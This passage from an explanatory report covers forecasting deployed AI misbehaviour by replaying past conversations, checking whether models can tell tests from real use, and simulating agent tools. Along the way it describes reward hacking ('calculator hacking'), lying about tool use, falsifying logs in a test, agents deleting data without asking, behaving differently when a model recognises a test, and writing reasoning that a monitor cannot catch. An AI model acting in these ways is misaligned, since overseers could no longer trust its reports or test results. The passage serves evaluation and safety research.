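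The comparison covers only thirteen cases. The two methods were both right or both wrong in eight of them, and only the simulation was right in the other five. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Three of those five cases are also from the same category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts about extremism, so that test could not predict a change. It produced a tie each time, which counts as a miss.

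The 1.5 threshold also depends on the real rates, so nobody can know before a release which categories will meet it. If we include small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59%). For GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast a fall in all nine categories, but three rose.

OpenAI knows before a release which changes the simulation predicts will be large. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in ten of those, which makes it a decent warning system. But the real rate changed by that much in only seven of the 12, so a forecast of a large change is a better reason to investigate than to cancel a release.

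The simulation can get the direction of a change right even when its rates are wrong. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the actual harassment rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6. Because the researchers compared two simulated rates, whatever made both too low largely cancelled out.

### How common will it be?

OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so for a misbehaviour that really occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

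| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row), which became three times as common. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. For harassment and fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's old rates were much closer to the actual new rates than the forecasts were.

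Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that the rates had not changed.

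The registered test measured how improbable each forecast made the real count. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

and lower is better. On this score the simulation did better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. Common misbehaviours affect the average most. If we left out fabricated facts, the simulation would win, and if we left out lying about tools, it would lose heavily. Against the challenging prompts it won six of nine categories.

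With GPT-5.4, the rates in eleven categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated rate was closer than the old rate in eight of those, but in only three of the other nine, where the old rate was hard to beat because little had changed. OpenAI could not have predicted from the old rates that lying about tools was about to triple. The shop owner has the same choice. Last month's failure rate may well be the best single guess for next month's, but it doesn't show whether the new model is worse than the old one.

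All these rates depend on what the graders counted. The same grader counts the cases before and after release, so if it misses half of them both times, the forecast will match the outcome, but both will be half the true rate. Preparing the data can also cause grading errors. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations made some replies look like fabricated facts, perhaps more so for one model than for the other. The shop could have the same problem if it masks names before replaying conversations, since a reply that correctly names the customer's mother would look fabricated.

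### What the baseline leaves out

The forecasting study didn't test a hand-written or generated suite, so the comparison of 92% with 54% doesn't show that replayed conversations predict better than one. Its baseline was the challenging prompts, which are also real conversations that OpenAI chose because its models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns in its system cards that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. Williams and colleagues consider them a strong baseline, as one might expect real conversations to predict real behaviour at least as well as invented ones. That is plausible, but a hand-written or generated suite could have scored higher or lower than 54%.

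The challenging prompts also had to do a job that OpenAI hadn't designed them for. To get a forecast rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts and q is the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit it to, and three points are few for a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line then predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4. A team that wants to know how often something will happen shouldn't expect to get it from a set of hard cases this way, but hard cases are still useful for finding out what the model does in them.

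### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is both the best argument for the method and its worst failure. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what six nights in a hotel would cost, the model might enter 6 × 140 in the browser tool and answer as though it had looked up the price. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the work the credit was for.

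Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misalignment in the study. People writing test cases probably wouldn't have thought of it. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer GPT-5's old conversations, and their audit of the replies detected it. The old conversations only needed to contain ordinary questions that led the new model to do it, not examples of the behaviour itself. Replaying conversations can therefore reveal failures that no earlier model had.

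This is one success, with a fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. It was also the only new kind of misalignment the company found in these conversations, so the audit couldn't be tested on any others. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which they have little evidence for.

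Once calculator hacking was on the list, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, because it implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the method in its present form.

### Changed conversations or an imperfect copy?

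A forecast can be wrong because users now write different things, or because the simulated system differs from the real one. The researchers separated these causes by adding a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then the product of two ratios:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)].

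In the first bracket, only the conversations differ, while the model and the simulated system stay the same. In the second, the conversations come from the same model, and the simulated system replaces the real one.

Suppose the shop's new agent promises a date for the money in 4% of its real replies. Replaying the old agent's conversations gave a forecast of 3%, and replaying the new agent's own conversations gives 2%. The forecast was three-quarters of the true rate, and 3/4 = 3/2 × 2/4. Using the old conversations made the estimate 1.5 times too high, while the simulated system halved it. The forecast was fairly close to the true rate only because these two errors partly cancelled.

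For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulated system. With a perfect copy of the real one, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users write. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the real product, a problem it has since corrected. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so differences between the simulated and real tools may have affected it in particular.

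The shop can find errors of the second kind before a release by having the old agent answer its own old conversations again and comparing the failure rate with the one in the original traces. If the agent promised a date in 8% of its real replies but only 4% of the replayed ones, something in the replay is wrong.

Scaling a new model's forecast by an earlier model's ratio of real to simulated rates doesn't always make it more accurate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine categories with the necessary figures, this correction makes four forecasts clearly better and three worse.

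The age of the conversations matters too. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, hoping to even out seasonal changes. They later found that in a typical category, the rate changed more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, so users didn't cause all of the variation. Even so, the researchers now think the most recent conversations would have worked better. But a shop that replaces its model in January may prefer conversations from the previous January, when customers were also returning presents.

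### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI first piloted the method in the system card for GPT-5.4. In April 2026 it still called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. In July, for the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and reported the difference between the two simulations. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while cases in which the model misrepresented its work fell by about 30%. The audit found no new kinds of misalignment and no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories could seem to have changed by chance.

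The company also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, as the shop could do with its old agent. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

In a forum post about their paper, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI never properly scored its April forecasts for GPT-5.5, because by July it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. If the shop wants to know whether its forecasts are any good, it should keep its old graders and replay software until it has checked those forecasts, even after building better tools.

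Some evidence also comes from agents. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was in general use among its employees, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from their earlier work, using a language model to imitate the tools. The simulation indicated that the new model would more often take serious actions its user would object to, such as deleting data without asking. Monitoring of the employees' real use showed an increase of similar size.

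### Rare failures

OpenAI says its method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

Even a large sample may contain few serious actions. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra. These counts are enough to show that Astra received fewer flags overall, but its flags average only about three for each of the 11 categories of misalignment. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, but by the rule of three, this is still compatible with one such action in every 18,000 tasks.

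The count may also be lower partly because the monitor missed more cases. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating there. Checking what the agent did, such as whether the right amount went to the right card, avoids this problem.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then weight the results to match how often each kind of conversation really occurs. The shop could replay every conversation in which a customer asked for the money on a different card, but only a tenth of the ordinary ones, and count each ordinary one ten times. This makes better use of a limited budget, but the replays can't include an impostor if none has ever written to the shop.

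### New features and new products

Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old product. If the new refund agent can look at photographs and book a courier, no prefix will include a request to collect a broken kettle from Dana's office. Customers will also change what they write once they learn what the agent can do. The four models in the study were closely related and had similar tools, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works after a large change in what a model can do. The shop has to test the courier feature with written cases and a small group of customers, as it did for the first version of the agent.

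Replaying an agent's conversations also takes more preparation than replaying a chat. The shop saves its order database at the start of each conversation, but a replay from the fourth message needs the records as they were then, including any refund the old agent had already issued. The new model must work on a copy of the database so that it doesn't refund real customers a second time.

The shop has no conversations to replay before it opens. The older shop's support tickets could serve as prefixes, but customers wrote them as emails and an employee wrote the replies. The shadow run would provide the first suitable prefixes, 1,200 of them if its 300 conversations have four customer messages each. If those were all independent, finding no failures would rule out only failures that affect more than about one reply in 400. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so the test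 would rule out even less. By comparison, OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations from each of its earlier models.

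## Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Even a suite with perfect coverage would mislead the shop if the agent behaved differently whenever it recognised a test. Suppose it issues refunds without waiting for a clear yes in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 5% of those it takes for real. If it takes a share d of all conversations for tests, its overall failure rate is

1% × d + 5% × (1 − d).

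If the agent recognises 99% of the cases in a suite as tests, the rate would be 1.04%. If it mistakes one in twenty real customer conversations for a test, the rate with customers would be 4.8%. Adding more cases of the same type to the suite would only make the 1.04% estimate more precise.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an early finding by Needham and colleagues (2025) that leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. OpenAI has since measured this ability in GPT-5.2 and checked whether replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests.

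### Three measurements on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared three sets of GPT-5.2's work: real ChatGPT conversations, replays in which it answered prefixes from its own earlier conversations, and runs of conventional evaluations. The evaluations ranged from competition mathematics and software repair to alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to scheme or cheat. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged each run on three measures:

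| Measure | What the judge decides | Conventional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the whole run looks like a test or like real use | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness | Whether the model's private reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | Whether the reasoning considers how somebody might grade or monitor the work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

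The detector recognised private evaluations as readily as public ones, so memorisation alone can't explain its results. Its reasoning mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`. That probably explains why it also recognised SWE-bench, even though the issues in it come from real software projects. The shop could likewise reveal that Marek's toaster ticket is a test if it kept his wording but presented it to the agent as "Case 14". Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

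For the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Even at the top of that range, the detector would label only 14% of replays as tests. With the invented failure rates above, a suite of such replays would have a failure rate of 4.4%, close to the 4.8% in real use.

GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, which is easier to make realistic than having a new model continue an older model's. Williams and colleagues also tried the harder case, using GPT-5.2's conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation. They predicted 2.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

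### Being recognisable, saying so and acting differently

The detection figure shows that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when a researcher asks, but not that it considers the question during a task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats spontaneous statements as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as something closer to an upper bound. GPT-5.2's awareness in alignment tests could therefore be anywhere from as little as 1.2% to nearly 100%.

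Looking inside the model narrows this range less than one might hope. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured the internal activity of six open models as they read test questions and real users' messages. In every model, a simple formula applied to one layer's activity separated the two better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to one set of test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the formula's score barely predicted which answers would contain one. The test questions and users' messages also differ in style and subject, so the formula may partly be detecting those differences.

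Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that follows a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it does not consider whether the conversation is real. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled employee conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

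A low rate of such reasoning isn't always reassuring. In one test, an agent records values that exceed a required limit and can falsify the log. Between a late stage of training and release, the rate of metagaming by OpenAI's o3 in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

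Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. This shows that a model can learn such behavior, but not how often it happens without such training. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about evaluation. Knecht and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

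Another approach is to make a test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave coding agents an impossible task and told them not to alter the tests that checked their work. A second model, the auditor, simulated the user and the tools. A judge then compared each test transcript with real ones. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as more realistic, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart.

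When the auditor could borrow real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. This is only weak evidence that recognising a test doesn't affect cheating, since the judge still identified the test about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues also note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested.

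A change in behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their tests more realistic, three of four models behaved worse and GPT-5.5 behaved better. But the realistic tests also contained subtler requests and less pressure, so the models were responding to different situations.

Whether the refund agent recognises a test probably matters more for some failures than for others. If it confuses Dana's two kettles, it will do so in tests and in real use. It is a greater concern if the agent waits for her clear yes only when it expects somebody to check, because a test suite would then give it a good score on a rule it doesn't reliably follow.

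### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model can recognise a test from the task or from the simulated environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They collected real sessions that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in a simulation. Most of the models they asked could not reliably pick out the simulated session, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at recognising the same simulation when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often explained that the stakes seemed unusually high.

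Souly and colleagues argue that some tasks may unavoidably make a model suspect a test, but that this does little harm if the same tasks occur in real use, where they would raise the same suspicion. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labelled real conversations as tests, and it judged the real conversations with harmful requests to be the least realistic.

The shop's impostor case will look suspicious to the agent, as a real impostor would. Suspicious surroundings are a bigger problem because they exist only in the test. If the order database contains only three customers and all of them have faulty kettles, the agent has evidence of a test that it will never see after launch.

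### Imitating the tools in 120,000 Codex runs

The files and services that a coding agent uses will have changed by the time anyone replays its run, just as the shop's order database will have. A typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and rebuilding everything they touched may be impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

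Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's employees, all from work for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.5 continued each run from the user's last message, and GPT-5.4 wrote the result of each tool call. The simulator could have up to four aids:

- The original run. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result, and it could adapt a result for a similar call. It could also reproduce problems such as a service that was briefly unavailable. These are worth keeping, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
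- The code from the right date, including files that nobody had yet added to the project's history. The simulator could run commands on this copy and return genuine results, provided that the commands needed no network or other outside system.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could find out what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

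Another copy of GPT-5.4 then read the beginning of a run and two endings for it, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

Testing the refund agent requires much less imitation, because the shop can restore a copy of its order database and run the real refund tools on it, just as the simulator ran commands on the old code. A model has to imitate only the services the shop can't copy, such as a courier's tracking system.

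### Replaying recorded tool results

A simpler method is to return the recorded result whenever the new agent calls a tool. Vispute and Kadam (2026) call this mock replay in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. They contrast it with live replay, which queries systems that have changed since the recording. They have not yet published experimental results.

Recordings work well for checking a repair. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points of a recorded failure and takes everything else from the record. The tool also counts the calls to each recorded function to detect when a run no longer matches the record. If the refund agent once paid a customer twice, the shop could add a safeguard and replay the incident to check whether it stops the second payment. A full replay without new code reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times,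 with no calls to a language model.

The method fails when a new agent takes a different path from the old one. If the old agent opened order 1042 first and the new one opens order 1077, the record contains no result for the new call. If the new agent has a 90% chance of repeating the old agent's call at each step, only 43% of eight-step runs (0.9⁸) will match the record to the end.

Leaving out the other 57% would bias the test, because the remaining runs would be those in which the new agent acted like the old one. The test would then miss both the new agent's improvements and its new mistakes.

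The software also needs a rule for which calls count as the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes comparing only tool names from comparing inputs and results as well, and notes that a changed account identifier usually matters. If the shop's software compared only names, it would answer a request for order 1077 with the record for order 1042, and the agent would see a delivered kettle instead of one in transit.

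Current software offers limited help with changed histories. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that can rerun an agent with its saved results. Its mode for testing changed histories is experimental, and a substituted tool result does not yet reach the agent during the rerun, so the shop couldn't use it to find out what the agent would have done if the kettle had still been in transit.

An imitating model can at least answer a call that nobody recorded. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps the model less once the new agent departs from that run, so the model has to rely more on the other three aids.

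### Building realistic tools without past runs

Before it opens, the shop has no original runs and no database of past calls, but it can copy its own systems and read from outside services. Staff can also start a database by calling the tools themselves. For example, they could look up an order that doesn't exist, request a refund twice and misspell a postcode, then save the exact replies.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that simulated tools built from observed behaviour resembled the real ones much more closely than tools built from documentation alone, which tended to return generic errors instead of the real server's specific codes. This matters because an agent that can recover from a generic "refund failed" message may not recover from the payment company's actual one.

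If a tool isn't available yet, a model can simulate its results. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a model that did this using the tools' specifications, the format of their responses and one reference run. Such results may be plausible but wrong, so *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator itself by checking each step against an answer that a program can verify. The shop could send the same fifty calls to its real refund tool and to the simulated one and count the differences.

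The next improvement is to remove signs of a test. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge's reasons for recognising tests included material that was "too clean", unrealistic users, artificial pressure and contradictory tool results. Using real prompts and code made the first three less common but contradictions slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more details to keep consistent. The shop can fill its test database with duplicate accounts, incomplete addresses and hundreds of unrelated orders. A database program will keep those records consistent more reliably than a language model.

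Teams without their own runs may also be able to build tests by continuing someone else's. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took public coding sessions, cut them partway through, and had a model write the next user messages and tool results. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests that the same model built from scratch. The comparison used only ten original sessions, each continued nine times. Coding sessions would be of little use for testing a refund agent, but the result suggests that a real beginning makes the rest of a test more convincing.

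### Does fooling one judge establish realism?

The Codex result of 49.5% shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two endings apart in that experiment, but it is weaker evidence of what a stronger model could do. Ahlqvist and colleagues had three Claude models compare tests of themselves with real conversations. The tests had a win rate of 66% with Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A team that used the cheapest model as its judge could conclude that its tests were realistic, then run them on an agent that recognises nearly all of them as tests.

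GPT-5.4 was also both simulator and judge in the Codex experiment. As judge, it may have missed oddities in the simulated tool results because it would have written them the same way. Over eight rounds, OpenAI used agents to improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn. This made the judge harder to fool, but it also fitted the simulator to that particular judge. A judge from another developer, not used during the tuning, would be a better check.

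A score near 50% can also mean either that the judge detects no difference or that it detects one but misidentifies which version is real. In the study by Souly and colleagues, most models did worse than chance on ordinary coding tasks. If that wasn't just noise, they were detecting a difference but misinterpreting it. A model that later learned which version was real could use the same difference to answer correctly.

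Finally, a judge can accept a wrong result. If the simulated courier reports that Dana's second kettle arrived yesterday, the message looks real, but the correct refund may now be different. The shop has to check such facts against its records.

The more direct test is to compare an agent's behaviour in the simulation with its behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues also did this, by having GPT-5.4 redo its own Codex tasks with simulated tools. The rates of different kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the employees' real sessions. This is stronger evidence than the judge's 49.5%, because developers want to predict those rates. The shop can't run this check until its shadow run has produced real sessions to compare against.

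## Public conversations for evaluators who have no logs

OpenAI could replay conversations because it had hundreds of thousands of recent ones. The refund agent's team has none before launch, and developers usually can't share private conversations with universities, governments or independent testers. The team and these outside groups can still replay conversations that other people have agreed to publish. How much they learn depends on how closely those conversations resemble the use they want to predict.

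### Who wrote the conversations in WildChat

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats published anonymously. People typed into a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the exact total as 1,039,785, from April 2023 to May 2024.

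People who find a chatbot on such a site differ from typical users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later release of WildChat with private records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By August or September 2024, about 55% of WildChat conversations asked the model to write something, compared with 12% of Copilot's. Simple factual questions made up 17% of WildChat and 49% of Copilot. WildChat's users were most like the small group who used Copilot most often.

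The later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so a forecast of harassment based on it would probably be too low. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the later months contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. Programs probably wrote these prompts, and the researchers excluded everything after August 2024 to avoid most of them.

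### Forecasting real misbehaviour from old chats

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI tested WildChat as a substitute for private data. They replayed about 100,000 randomly sampled WildChat conversations with newer OpenAI models. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replays with the rates in real use, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

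Williams and colleagues report this experiment for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 4 or 24 in 100,000. That is a respectable result, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and involved much weaker models.

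WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll gives somewhat different figures because it also covers o3 and GPT-5. With five models, they could rank the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. The overall correlation between forecast and real rates was higher (0.65), but it partly reflects lasting differences between categories. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one.

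Outside evaluators are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the blog post, which covered more models, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

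### Much larger errors for agent work

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their categories closest to agents' work: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure. Across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which would be impossible if every agent-like forecast were 37 times worse than the rest. But an evaluator without private data can't tell which forecasts are far off.

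The likely cause is that WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. These conversations give a model no chance to misread a database result or misreport a half-finished refund. People also ask for different things when a model has tools. For example, *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of models with web search were more likely to ask for current information.

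Even the factor of 37 may understate the problem for agents. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve agent work than in Codex. Neither study used WildChat to forecast how an agent behaves over dozens of tool calls. One of the worst failures for the shop would be an agent telling Dana it has refunded her when it hasn't. This counts as misrepresenting finished work, so it belongs to the group with the least reliable forecasts.

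### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different developers, who can't share private conversations with each other. Fifteen models from four developers each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. Because developers disagree about what a model should refuse, the researchers asked the grader, GPT-5.4, whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of misbehaviours.

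Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented situations. One model plays the user and the tools over several messages to try to bring out serious problems, such as deception or resistance to oversight, and another scores the conversation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

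It is odd that ordinary old chats and invented emergencies should give almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them:

- Models may have a general level of safety that shows in both settings. A model that handles everyday requests well would then also tend to behave well when the stakes are high.
- Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common failures, such as giving in to bad requests, inventing facts or following instructions poorly. The agreement would then show little about rare, serious misbehaviour, because neither ranking would be measuring much of it.

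Evaluators could test the second explanation by ranking the models on Petri's scores for deception alone, or for resistance to oversight alone. If those rankings differed from WildChat's, the overall agreement would come from the common failures. Release dates may also contribute to the agreement, because Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets of scores. Any two measures that improve with each generation will both rank newer models above older ones.

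The 0.97 and the 63.9% are compatible because they measure different things. The 63.9% is for predictions about closely related OpenAI models, made for one misbehaviour at a time and checked against real use. The 0.97 is for overall scores across a more varied group of models, with one test checked against another. A team choosing between two recent models is closer to the situation behind the 63.9%.

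The comparison also has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names in the Petri results from release dates. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as the grader, may favour OpenAI's models because they follow similar policies. Grading with o3 instead reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference.

### Public records of agents at work

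Since WildChat, researchers have published records of agents using tools, mostly for programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a program that saves coding sessions alongside the code. The sessions include the developers' messages, the agents' replies and about two million tool calls.

Developers save a session only when they keep some of the work, so SWE-chat misses some failures. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned, unrecorded sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

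*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) avoids much of this bias. GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents on public projects, so the researchers could collect 635,886 runs without asking developers to install anything. The dataset includes runs that ended in an error and runs whose code nobody accepted. Nearly all the runs come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. The project's instruction file or the comment that started a run is often hard to recover, and a replay without it would give the new agent less information than the old one had.

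| Dataset | Contents | Main gaps | Comparison with private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About a million chats with ChatGPT, 2023–2024 | Tools; typical users | Misbehaviour rates, by OpenAI |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 coding sessions, 2026 | Abandoned work; private company code | A few figures on how people use Claude Code |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 coding runs, May 2025 to September 2026 | Other agents; some instructions | None reported |

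Baumann and colleagues compared the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat with figures that Anthropic had published from its private data. The agent's turns were broadly similar in length, but in SWE-chat it stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. They did not compare rates of misbehaviour, so OpenAI's WildChat test still has no equivalent for agents.

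Other collections are smaller or less complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 14,789 sessions that developers exported to GitHub with the tool SpecStory. *TraceLab* (2026) measures real coding traffic to help engineers run models efficiently, but Richards and colleagues note that its public version has no prompts, tool inputs or agent output, which makes it useless for replay. They also describe a Microsoft study of 13.5 million coding conversations that published only totals. More data may follow, since Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announces that developers can upload traces directly. Trace Commons also asks developers to donate sessions from open-source work in *An open commons for code agent traces*.

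### Turning public traces into tests

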